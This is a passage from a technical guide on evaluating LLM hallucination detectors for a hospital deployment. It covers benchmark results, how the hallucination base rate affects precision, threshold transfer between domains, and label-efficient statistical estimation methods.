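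Anyone who adopts a published probe must also use the same observer at the same numerical precision. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally loaded an observer at a different precision, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

### Checks sold by cloud providers

A hospital's cloud provider may sell a groundedness check, a service that compares an answer with supplied documents. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) tested two of these services, Microsoft's Azure Groundedness and Google's Vertex AI Grounding, along with five other detectors. Microsoft's service returns a yes-or-no verdict. Google's returns a probability that the answer is faithful, and the study counted anything below 0.5 as a hallucination.

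The benchmark has about 6,500 examples from news, law, science, medicine and other fields. Half are hallucinated, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50. The last two columns show accuracy on two of its sources, PubMedQA (questions about medical research) and summaries of government reports.

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | PubMedQA | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
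| Quotient Detections | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MiniCheck (7B version) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Ragas Faithfulness | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Azure Groundedness | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Vectara HHEM 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Vertex AI Grounding | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

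Emery and colleagues work for Quotient AI, which makes the top-ranked detector. Neither cloud service did better than the best open models. Azure's score may be too high, because 304 of the longest examples exceeded the service's limit on document length and got no result.

The test is very different from how a hospital would use a detector. Many of its hallucinated summaries are correct summaries of some other document, which should be much easier to catch than one wrong dose in an otherwise accurate paragraph. Emery and colleagues also added ten irrelevant passages to every faithful example but to none of the hallucinated ones, which makes false alarms more likely than if both had the same amount of irrelevant text.

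Text length affected the detectors differently. Quotient Detections and MiniCheck, which judge each sentence separately, caught nearly every hallucinated summary but also flagged many faithful ones. Emery and colleagues attribute this to the loss of context between sentences. False flags may also accumulate, since one flagged sentence is enough to flag the whole answer. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct sentences, independently of one another, it will flag $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, of correct ten-sentence answers. Lynx and Vectara's detector, which read the text as a whole, did better on long summaries and worse on short sentence pairs. *PHANTOM*, a benchmark of questions about long financial documents, found that models had severe difficulty detecting hallucinations without fine-tuning.

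PubMedQA is the source closest to the hospital's own material. Both cloud services did only slightly better than guessing on it, while Lynx scored 0.93. Lynx might be unusually good at medical text, but Emery and colleagues suspect that some detectors were trained on datasets in the benchmark, so 0.93 could be an in-domain score. The hospital should find out what Lynx was trained on before choosing it based on that score.

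## Setting the alarm threshold when the hallucination rate is unknown

The hospital has to choose a score above which somebody rereads the answer, whichever detector it picks. Published results are little help here. Li and colleagues, for example, use AUROC as their main measure, which doesn't depend on the threshold or the hallucination rate. A detector can therefore rank the hospital's answers well and still produce mostly false alarms.

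### How the base rate determines precision

Suppose the hospital checks $N$ answers with a base rate of $\pi$, and the detector has a recall of $R$ and a false-positive rate of $F$. There are $\pi N$ hallucinated answers, and the detector flags $R\pi N$ of them. There are $(1-\pi)N$ correct answers, and it flags $F(1-\pi)N$ of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and $N$ cancels out:

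$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

If 30% of trivia answers are hallucinated, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has a precision of $0.24/(0.24+0.07)$, or 77%, on trivia. If only 2% of answers about protocols are hallucinated, and recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, precision falls to $0.016/(0.016+0.098)$, or 14%. In 10,000 of these answers, the detector would raise 160 true alarms and 980 false ones, so staff would reread about seven answers for every error they found.

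The same formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds of hallucination before the check, multiplied by $R/F$:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{R}{F}$$

At a base rate of 2%, the odds that an output is hallucinated are 1 to 49 before the check. For half the alarms to be real, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, $R/F$, would have to be 49. A detector with 80% recall would therefore need a false-positive rate of about 1.6%.

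A stricter threshold can get closer to that. If the scores of hallucinated and correct answers follow two normal curves with the same spread, the detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.93. Raising its threshold until the false-positive rate is 1% lowers its recall to 42%.

| Base rate | Precision with recall 80%, false-positive rate 10% | Precision with recall 42%, false-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
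| 2% | 14% | 46% |
| 10% | 47% | 82% |
| 30% | 77% | 95% |
| 70% | 95% | 99% |

At a 2% base rate, the stricter threshold gives 84 true alarms and 98 false ones in 10,000 answers, but it misses 116 of the 200 errors. At 30%, the looser threshold already has good precision, and the stricter one would miss 1,740 of the 3,000 errors for little benefit. The hospital can't choose sensibly between them without some idea of its base rate.

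Many test sets contain a much higher proportion of hallucinations than real use does. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that HaluEval is balanced between hallucinated and correct answers, while real data are skewed. Its most accurate single detector classified 93% of HaluEval answers correctly. If the detector was equally accurate on both kinds of answer, 93% of its alarms on HaluEval were correct. With the same error rates and a hallucination rate of 2%, 22% of its alarms would be correct.

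A study of financial data shows how large this effect can be in practice. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, examined a program that looked for economic announcements by scanning stock-index futures prices for sudden moves. Official calendars showed which of its detections were real. They compared three sets of candidate dates:

| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
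|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs reports) | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 18% |

Someone who had tested the program on the first two sets might have expected a precision of about 95% on the third. The Federal Reserve dates contained no non-events, so they gave no information about the false-positive rate, but the first Fridays did. According to the published counts, the program flagged 11 of the 36 first Fridays that had no jobs report, a false-positive rate of 31%. Putting that rate, the 68% recall on first Fridays and the third set's base rate into the formula gives a precision of 21%, close to the measured 18%.

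The hospital should therefore ask for a detector's recall and false-positive rate on the source data, rather than its precision. However, the price scan was a more favorable case than the hospital's. It applied one fixed rule to one kind of data, and its false-positive rate changed little between the last two sets. The calendars also provided the new base rate, which the hospital doesn't have.

### Detectors that reproduce their training data's hallucination rate

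A trained detector's scores also reflect the hallucination rate in its training data. Huang and Lane found this in two of the fine-tuned detectors on SHAM-Bench. In PsiloQA's training data, 96% of the examples contain a hallucination, and the detector trained on them marks far too much text in question-answering datasets where hallucinations are rare. The other detector is a Llama model trained on RAGTruth. Few words in its training summaries are hallucinated, and it predicts similarly low rates on other collections of summaries, where it misses many errors.

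On eight of the nine test sets, PsiloQA's marks were about as precise as random ones. Marking words at random would give a precision equal to the share of words that are hallucinated, and PsiloQA's span precision was within 0.02 of that share. Both were 0.03 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.47 on the older Zhou summaries. The comparison is approximate because these figures are averages over answers, but it suggests that PsiloQA's high F1 on the Zhou summaries came mostly from marking a lot of text in a dataset with many errors.

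LettuceDetect and the Llama model were both trained on RAGTruth, but LettuceDetect's recall on the Zhou summaries was 0.75 and the Llama model's was 0.42, so the training base rate alone does not determine recall.

Bayes' rule explains why a classifier's output depends on its training base rate. For an answer with features $x$,

$$\frac{p(y=1 \mid x)}{p(y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid y=1)}{p(x \mid y=0)}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

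Suppose an answer's features are ten times as common among correct answers as among hallucinated ones. A classifier of whole answers, trained on data in which 96% of answers are hallucinated, starts from odds of 24 to 1 that the answer is hallucinated. The features reduce those odds to 2.4 to 1, a 71% probability. In a domain where 4% of answers are hallucinated, the same features should give odds of 1 to 240, a probability of 0.4%. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag the answer in this domain even though it is almost certainly correct.

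If only the base rate differs, the repair is simple. Write $\pi_s$ for the source base rate and $\pi_t$ for the target one. Adding a constant to every score's log-odds removes the old base rate and puts in the new one:

$$b = \log\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t} - \log\frac{\pi_s}{1-\pi_s}$$

The shift doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same, and the effect is the same as moving the threshold. But the hospital doesn't know $\pi_t$. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) applies a shift of this kind to a model that predicts clinical outcomes. The paper chooses $b$ so that the average corrected score matches the rate in a pilot sample with known outcomes, and it states that this is not a method for unlabelled data.

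Huang and Lane advise developers to keep enough examples of hallucinations in the training data while preserving, or explicitly modelling, the distribution they expect in deployment. A deployer who doesn't know the hallucination rate in deployment can't follow the second part of that advice.

### Moving a threshold from one dataset to another

Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested how a threshold set on one dataset works on another with a very different base rate. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, for a total of 600 answers. The models were wrong 2.5% of the time on ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions, 74% on Natural Questions, and 93% on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions.

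Cherif then scored the answers with six detection methods. Some compare repeated answers to the same question, and others ask a model to rate an answer or check it against evidence. For each method, he chose the threshold with the best F1 on one dataset and applied it to all three. The table gives the average F1 over the six methods. The last row is calculated from the base rates.

| Threshold chosen on | ARC-Challenge | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
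|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag every answer) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The scores of 0.82 and 0.85 look like successful transfer between Natural Questions and TruthfulQA, but they are lower than the scores for flagging everything. Thresholds from either dataset probably flag most answers, which gives a high F1 where most answers are wrong and an F1 near zero on ARC-Challenge. Cherif also concludes that the base rates dominate the result. (It is odd that a threshold chosen for its F1 did worse on its own dataset than flagging everything, which is itself a possible threshold. The paper does not explain this.)

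Maximizing F1 on the source domain is a poor way to choose a threshold for a new domain. If hallucinations are common in the source domain, the resulting threshold will flag too many outputs in a domain where they are rare.

Three of the six methods also appeared to give slightly higher scores to correct answers than to hallucinated ones. They were semantic entropy, a language model used as a judge, and a method that retrieves evidence for each claim. Cherif reversed their scores before testing transfer, which he could do only because he had labels. Even after the reversal, their AUROCs over all 600 answers were between 0.45 and 0.53, so they may have had almost no signal rather than being reliably backwards. The result is much the same for a deployer, because no threshold works on a score that doesn't separate correct answers from hallucinated ones.

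The numerical scale of a score can be just as misleading. Self-consistency, which measures disagreement between repeated answers, had a better AUROC of 0.64. It scores answers on a scale where 1 means certain hallucination. Most scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, yet 39% to 69% of the answers in that range were hallucinated. A hospital that set the threshold at 0.5 because it seemed neutral would have missed nearly all of them.

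HalluScan is a small study whose ARC-Challenge figures depend on five hallucinated answers, all from the same model. Its labels come from automatic comparison with reference answers, and larger models might behave differently. But the arithmetic behind the table doesn't depend on these limitations, and a deployer who moves from a dataset with many errors to one with few should expect the same kind of failure.

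### Estimating the base rate from the share of flagged answers

The hospital can count how many of its own answers the detector flags. Call that share $q$. It includes the hallucinated answers that the detector catches and the correct ones that it flags by mistake, so $q = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$. Solving for the base rate gives

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers.

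Suppose the detector again has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, measured on trivia, and it flags 11.4% of the hospital's answers. The estimated base rate is $(0.114-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)$, or 2%. If recall and the false-positive rate are the same on the protocols, this estimate is correct, and the precision formula gives 14%.

Now suppose that on the protocols the detector's recall is actually 60% and its false-positive rate is 5%, and that 10% of answers are hallucinated. It flags $0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.05$, or 10.5% of them. Still using the trivia values, the hospital estimates a hallucination rate of $(0.105-0.10)/0.70$, or 0.7%, when the true rate is 14 times higher. It would also conclude that only about 5% of its alarms were real, when 57% were, and it might switch off a useful detector.

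#### The assumption behind the correction

The correction assumes that the detector has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both domains. Lee and colleagues write this as $\Pr_{\mathbb{P}}(\hat{Z} \mid Z) = \Pr_{\mathbb{Q}}(\hat{Z} \mid Z)$, where $Z$ is the true label, $\hat{Z}$ is the detector's verdict, $\mathbb{P}$ is the data to be measured, and $\mathbb{Q}$ is the labelled data that supplied the error rates. The two domains may differ only by label shift, which here means a difference in how often answers are hallucinated.

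Lee and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and the same prompt on both sets of data. In a simulation, they fixed the true accuracy of the test answers at 50% and varied that of the labelled answers from 25% to 75%. The correction stayed unbiased, while several alternatives did not. However, the simulated judge had the same error rates throughout, so the simulation shows that the correction works when the base rate changes, but not whether it works on a new kind of text. Their test on real data, which used human comparisons of chatbots' answers, drew the labelled and test examples from the same collection.

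They acknowledge that the assumption can fail if the length or style of an answer affects the judge. They suggest measuring the error rates separately for short and long answers, correcting each group, and then combining the results. The hospital can't do this with trivia because it has no long trivia answers to measure.

Dubanowska and colleagues' test of SAPLMA on SQuAD gives good reason to doubt the assumption that a detector's error rates carry over to a new domain. SAPLMA flagged every SQuAD answer, although only about a quarter were hallucinated. With any recall below 100% carried over from RAGTruth, the correction would have produced an estimated hallucination rate above 100%.

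#### Errors when hallucinations are rare

The false-positive rate matters most when hallucinations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows the same effect for language models that count posts breaking a platform's rules. In the hospital example, where the base rate is 2%, a one-point increase in the false-positive rate raises the estimate by about 1.4 percentage points, to 3.4%, while a ten-point drop in recall lowers it by only 0.3 points.

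There is also sampling error, even if the assumption holds. Suppose the hospital measured recall on $m_h$ hallucinated trivia answers and the false-positive rate on $m_c$ correct ones, and counted flags in $n$ answers about protocols. In the notation used here, Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\pi}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + \hat{\pi}^2\,\dfrac{R(1-R)}{m_h} + (1-\hat{\pi})^2\,\dfrac{F(1-F)}{m_c}}{(R-F)^2}$$

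With 300 hallucinated trivia answers, 700 correct ones and 10,000 answers about protocols, the estimated hallucination rate of 2% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points and a 95% interval from 0 to about 5%. More than 90% of the variance comes from the 700 correct trivia answers, so checking more protocol answers would barely narrow the interval.

If the flagged share is below the assumed false-positive rate, the corrected estimate of the hallucination rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, replaces negative estimates with zero. Such a zero should not reassure the hospital, because it may only mean that the false-positive rate is lower on protocols than on trivia.

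A detector that flags nothing gives even less information. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's automated assistant for ordering food and drink. The automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which people found 23 defects, because the developers had never connected the gate to the language model that judged quality. That cause is unusual, but the same problem arises with any alarm whose recall and false-positive rate are both zero. The correction becomes 0 divided by 0, so the hospital's observations are compatible with every base rate.

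#### Repeating the estimate at a second threshold

The hospital can partly check the assumption by repeating the calculation at another threshold. If only the base rate has changed, every threshold should give the same estimate, apart from sampling error. At the stricter threshold from the earlier table, the detector's recall on trivia is 42% and its false-positive rate is 1%. If the scores in the failed example follow normal curves with the same spread as before, the detector flags about 2.5% of the protocol answers at that threshold. This gives an estimate of 3.6%, five times the 0.7% from the looser threshold. Both estimates are wrong, but their disagreement shows that something other than the base rate has changed.

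Agreement would be weaker evidence, because recall and the false-positive rate can change in ways that happen to give matching estimates. Using the correction to calculate a range reflects this uncertainty better than a single estimate does. In the failed example, the hospital might allow for a recall between 60% and 90% and a false-positive rate between 5% and 15%. A flagged share of 10.5% is then compatible with any base rate from 0 to 10%. That range includes the true rate but is too wide to determine which threshold to use.

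### Choosing a threshold without target labels

The hospital can't work out the best threshold, so it has to decide which quantity it most wants to control. Three simple rules each hold a different quantity fixed.

| Rule | What it controls | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review budget | The number of answers people reread | Precision, recall and the number of errors missed |
| Target share of flagged answers | The proportion of answers flagged, while the scores stay similar | Precision and recall; the workload grows with use |
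| Source threshold | Recall and the false-positive rate, but only under pure label shift | The number of alarms and their precision |

#### A fixed review budget

With a review budget, staff reread the highest-scoring answers first and stop when they run out of time. This method doesn't require a known hallucination rate or scores on a meaningful scale, but the scores must rank the answers usefully. It would have kept SAPLMA from flagging every SQuAD answer, although it could not have improved SAPLMA's ranking.

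Suppose staff can reread 500 of 10,000 answers, 200 of which are hallucinated. If the example detector ranks protocol answers as well as trivia answers, the 500 it flags will include about 127 of the 200 errors. If it ranks them no better than chance, the 500 will include about 10. The hospital rereads the same number of answers in both cases and can't tell the cases apart until somebody checks what the reviewers find.

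The base rate also limits what even a perfect detector could achieve. At a 2% base rate, at most 40% of the 500 flagged answers can be hallucinated. At 30%, reviewers can catch at most 17% of the 3,000 hallucinated answers by checking 500. If the hospital can't accept missing that many, it needs more reviewers or a better generator, because changing the threshold won't help.

Ranking a whole batch works only if staff can wait for the check. If doctors read answers immediately, the hospital has to set a cut-off from earlier scores, such as the 500th highest of the last 10,000. The number of alarms then varies with the number of questions and with any change in the scores.

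#### A target share of flagged answers

A target share also uses the ranking, but the workload grows with the number of answers. Some deployers may want to set the share equal to the base rate they expect. If that guess is right, precision equals recall, because the number of flagged answers equals the number of hallucinated ones. If the hospital uses the trivia rate of 30% when the real rate is 2%, it will flag 3,000 of 10,000 answers, and at most 200 of those can be hallucinations.

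This rule can also hide a rise in hallucinations. If a model update doubles the number of hallucinations and the hospital keeps resetting its cut-off to flag 5% of answers, the number of alarms won't change. A fixed daily budget has the same problem.

#### The source threshold

With a threshold carried over from the trivia data, the number of alarms can rise and fall, but the hospital can't tell whether a rise means more hallucinations or more false alarms. It should at least choose the threshold by its false-positive rate or recall on trivia rather than by F1, which depends on how common hallucinations are in the trivia data. A strict threshold needs many examples, because even with 700 correct trivia answers, a false-positive rate of 1% depends on only seven answers above the threshold.

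Conformal methods, which set thresholds by ranking new examples against labelled ones, can turn this into a formal guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) sets a hallucination threshold using only hallucinated answers, so that expected recall is at least a chosen value. In the simplest version, a hospital that wanted 80% recall and had 300 hallucinated trivia answers would sort the answers' detector scores and flag any new answer that scored at or above the 60th lowest. A new hallucinated answer from the same distribution would score below that threshold at most 60 times in 301, or just under 20%.

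This argument doesn't use the base rate, so a change in the base rate doesn't affect it. The guarantee does require hallucinated protocol answers to have the same distribution of scores as hallucinated trivia answers, and it doesn't limit false alarms. A guarantee about false alarms would require the same of correct answers. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (2026) finds that, for a fixed score, its ranking argument requires only that the examples a user does not want to select have the same distribution of scores in both domains. For the hospital, those are the correct answers. But trivia and protocol answers look so different that there is little reason to expect the scores of the correct ones to match.

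Another approach uses the detector's own predictions on the new data as labels to set the threshold. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) studies this for classifiers that return a set of possible labels. Its guarantee depends on how well the classifier does on the source data and on a limit to how much the inputs with each label differ between the source and new data. The hospital would need labels to measure that difference. In the paper's experiments on images, the method reduced the loss of reliability but returned larger sets. A hallucination detector has only two labels, so a set that contains both leaves the answer undecided.

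For a hospital with no labels yet, a review budget is the safest starting point, because it can't overwhelm staff with alarms and doesn't depend on a guessed base rate. The hospital can also record how many answers exceed the trivia threshold and investigate if that number changes suddenly. The reviewers' verdicts will be the first direct evidence of the detector's precision on protocols, but they won't show how many errors it missed, because nobody will have read the answers below the cut-off.

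## Checking the detector on the target domain before and after launch

The hospital may never get the thousands of labelled protocol answers it would need to train its own detector, but a few hundred is more realistic. A pharmacist who spends five minutes on each answer can label 200 in about 17 hours, and 200 labelled answers are enough for a first check of a detector trained elsewhere.

The hospital should save these labels for that check. If it also uses them to choose a threshold or pick the best of several detectors, the chosen detector's score on the same answers will probably be too high, and the final check will need new labels.

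### What unlabelled answers can reveal

Two comparisons take almost no effort. In the first, the hospital tests for covariate shift by training a small classifier to tell trivia answers from protocol answers. The classifier should use the same features as the detector, because differences in other features can't affect the detector. Trivia and protocol answers will almost certainly be easy to tell apart, since length alone separates them.

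The second comparison is between the detector's scores on the two sets. If nearly all the protocol answers score above the trivia threshold, as happened when SAPLMA moved to SQuAD, the threshold is probably useless.

Garg and colleagues went further and tried to estimate a classifier's accuracy in a new domain without labels. Their method, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, call average thresholded confidence, has four steps. For a detector with the usual threshold of 0.5, they are:

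1. Convert each score $p$ into a confidence $c$, the larger of $p$ and $1-p$.
2. Measure the detector's error rate on held-out trivia answers. With a base rate of 30%, a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, it is 13%.
3. Find the confidence $t$ that has 13% of the trivia answers below it.
4. Count the share of protocol answers with a confidence below $t$. This share is the estimated error rate on the protocols.

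If 24% of protocol answers fall below $t$, the estimated accuracy is 76%.

Garg and colleagues compared such estimates with true accuracy, mostly for image classifiers. For text, the estimates were off by an average of 1.6 percentage points on Amazon reviews and 7.1 on online comments. The comments task is closer to hallucination detection because both have only two labels. For images, the better version of the method was off by 4 to 10 points on average when the new images showed the same kinds of object as the training data, and by 7 to 18 when they showed kinds that were missing from it. Moving from trivia to protocols looks more like the second, harder case.

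The method can't detect confident mistakes. If SAPLMA had been highly confident in its SQuAD verdicts, the method would have estimated its accuracy at close to 100%, even though about three quarters of those verdicts were wrong. Accuracy is also the wrong measure when hallucinations are rare, since a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate if 2% of outputs are hallucinations.

Newer work on language models has the same difficulty. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between a model's answers to adjust its confidence without labels. The paper notes that its guarantee no longer holds when the calibration and test data come from different distributions. A version that relied on token probabilities did worse than the unadjusted probabilities when it was moved between sets of mathematics problems. A version that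 learned its first stage from data handled the change better. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) aims to predict a model's performance, with an interval, from measured differences between the model's training data and the unlabelled target data. Such an estimator has to learn from cases with known results, so the hospital could trust the interval only if its own case resembled those.

Asking the generator each question several times and treating the majority answer as correct can label the model's confident failures as successes. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tried this with a method that estimates confidence from a record of a model's past successes and failures. On questions where the majority was wrong, confidence was 0.13 to 0.25 higher than with true labels.

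### Two hospitals with identical unlabelled data

An example shows why no method of this kind can work everywhere. Suppose a detector returns only "flag" or "pass". On 1,000 trivia answers, it flags 350 of the 500 hallucinated answers and 50 of the 500 correct ones. Two hospitals then each run it on 1,000 of their own answers, and it flags 160 in each set.

In hospital A, as on trivia, 87.5% of flagged answers and 25% of passed answers are hallucinated. In hospital B, recall is still 70% and the false-positive rate is still 10%, but hallucinations are rarer.

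| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and hallucinated | 140 | 70 |
| Flagged but correct | 20 | 90 |
| Passed but hallucinated | 210 | 30 |
| Passed and correct | 630 | 810 |
| Base rate | 35% | 10% |
| Detector's error rate | 23% | 12% |

Both hospitals see 160 flags and 840 passes, so those numbers can't be used to tell them apart. Hospital A has covariate shift and hospital B has label shift, and an estimate that is right for one is wrong for the other. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, we can determine its accuracy in the new domain only if our assumptions about the shift allow just one rule connecting inputs to labels.

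A bad result from unlabelled data is therefore a reason to stop and investigate, but a good one isn't enough to justify a launch. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows what a few target labels can add. It limits a model's error rate by setting thresholds for when the model declines a question. Llama answered 69.5% of ARC-Challenge, a dataset of school science questions, when the threshold was set on that dataset, but 28.8% when it was set on another multiple-choice dataset. Two other models answered none of the questions with a threshold from the other dataset. The paper concludes that certifying a threshold for a domain requires labelled examples from that domain.

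### How much 200 labels can show

Suppose the pharmacist labels 200 protocol answers chosen at random and the base rate is 5%. About 10 of the answers will be hallucinated, although chance could easily make it 4 or 16. If the detector flagged 8 of the 10, its estimated recall is 80%. The Wilson interval, which works better than the usual textbook formula for small samples, shows how uncertain that is. For an estimated recall $\hat{R}$ based on $m$ hallucinated answers, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

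$$\frac{\hat{R} + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{R}(1-\hat{R})}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{m}}$$

With $m = 10$, the interval runs from 49% to 94%. The detector might miss half of all errors or almost none.

The same labels give a more certain estimate of the false-positive rate, because 190 of the answers are correct. If the detector flagged 19 of them, its false-positive rate is 10%, with an interval of 7% to 15%. Of the 27 answers it flagged in total, 8 are hallucinations, so its precision is 30%, with an interval of 16% to 49%.

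Narrowing the interval for recall takes more hallucinated answers, and at a low base rate they are expensive to find:

| Hallucinated answers found | 95% interval if recall is 80% | Random labels needed at a 5% base rate | At a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 200 | 500 |
| 25 | 61% to 91% | 500 | 1,250 |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 2,000 | 5,000 |
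| 250 | 75% to 85% | 5,000 | 12,500 |

Estimating recall $R$ to within about $\pm h$ takes roughly $z^2R(1-R)/(\pi h^2)$ labels on randomly sampled outputs, where $\pi$ is the base rate of hallucinations and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For example, if recall is 80% and the base rate is 5%, an interval of ±10 points takes about 1,230 labels.

### Labelling more of the high-scoring answers

The hospital can do better by labelling more of the answers that are likely to be hallucinated. It divides its answers into bands by detector score and labels a random sample from each band. To correct for the uneven sampling, it multiplies the hallucination rate in each band's sample by the total number of answers in that band.

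Suppose 10,000 protocol answers contain 500 hallucinated ones, and the detector has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. It flags 1,350 answers. The pharmacist labels 200 of the flagged answers (the top band), 100 of the next 2,000 by score (the middle band), and 100 of the remaining 6,650 (the bottom band). She finds 60 hallucinated answers in the top band, 4 in the middle and none at the bottom. The estimated number of hallucinated answers is $1{,}350 \times 0.30 = 405$ in the top band and $2{,}000 \times 0.04 = 80$ in the middle, so estimated recall is $405/485$, or 84%. Without weighting each band by its size, the estimate would be $60/64$, or 94%.

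A single hallucinated answer in the bottom band can change the recall estimate substantially. If she had found one there, it would have represented about 67 others, and the estimated recall would have dropped to 73%.

The best division of the labels depends on what the hospital wants to measure. If the scores follow the normal curves used for the threshold examples, 400 labels give these standard errors:

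| How the 400 labels are divided | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 8.9 points | 6.2 points |
| 200 flagged, 100 just below the threshold, 100 from the rest | 9.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 65 flagged, 155 just below the threshold, 180 from the rest | 7.6 points | 5.7 points |

Concentrating labels on flagged answers halves the uncertainty in precision but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in recall, because recall depends on errors that the detector missed. These missed errors are most common just below the threshold. The last design estimates recall as precisely as labeling about 550 randomly chosen answers would.

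In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of sampling on 8,000 multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.5 had answered. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and estimated its overall accuracy, which was 80.5%. The confidence figures did not need to be accurate, because the method uses them only to form groups. Over 5,000 simulated audits with 200 labels each, the typical error was 2.5 points when each group received labels in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when every group received the same number. A plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation did worse than not grouping. Most answers fell into a few groups, and equal allocation gave too many labels to the small ones.

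### Combining human labels with detector scores

The detector has also scored thousands of answers that nobody has labelled. *Prediction-powered inference* is a way to use those scores without trusting them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any quantity that a model can predict, and the hospital could use it to estimate its base rate:

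$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the human label for the $i$-th of $n$ randomly chosen answers, $f$ is the detector's verdict (1 for a flag and 0 for a pass), and $N$ is the number of unlabelled answers. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much the detector's verdicts affect the result. When $\lambda$ is 0, the formula uses only the human labels, and when it is 1, the formula reduces to the original method.

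Suppose the detector flags 13.5% of the 10,000 unlabelled answers but 15% of the 400 labelled ones, and 5.5% of the labelled answers are hallucinated. The labelled sample contains too many flagged answers, so it probably contains too many hallucinated ones. The estimated hallucination rate therefore drops from 5.5% to 5.1% with $\lambda = 0.28$, or to 4.0% with $\lambda = 1$.

On average, the two shares of flagged answers in the brackets are equal, so the correction adds no bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that this holds for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the predictions are biased. Unlike the rate correction used to estimate the base rate from trivia, the method doesn't assume that the detector's error rates stay the same in the new domain. It does require the labelled answers to be a random sample of the hospital's answers. Lee and colleagues show that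 prediction-powered estimates can become biased when the labelled and unlabelled data come from different distributions, so trivia labels can't replace protocol labels here.

The best weight is the covariance of $y$ and $f$ divided by the variance of $f$, which is 0.28 for the example detector at a base rate of 5%. With 400 labels, this weight gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for the labels alone and 1.6 with $\lambda = 1$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ makes the estimate worse than using the labels alone because most of the detector's flags are false alarms. Even the best weight helps only about as much as 100 extra labels would.

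*PPI++* (2023) chooses $\lambda$ automatically from the data and claims that this is "essentially never worse" than either alternative. That holds for large samples, but Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that the method can do worse than the labels alone when labels are scarce. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out the conditions under which this happens. The method has to estimate the correlation between predictions and labels from the same few labels, and errors in that estimate make its results less accurate. For normally distributed data, the version that splits the labels into two halves improves on the labels alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n/2 - 2}$, which is 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 400. The example detector's correlation is about 0.45, above both thresholds. Yes-or-no labels need a longer formula, but if the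 predictions are pure noise, the variance is multiplied by only $1 + 2/(n-2)$, a 0.5% increase with 400 labels.

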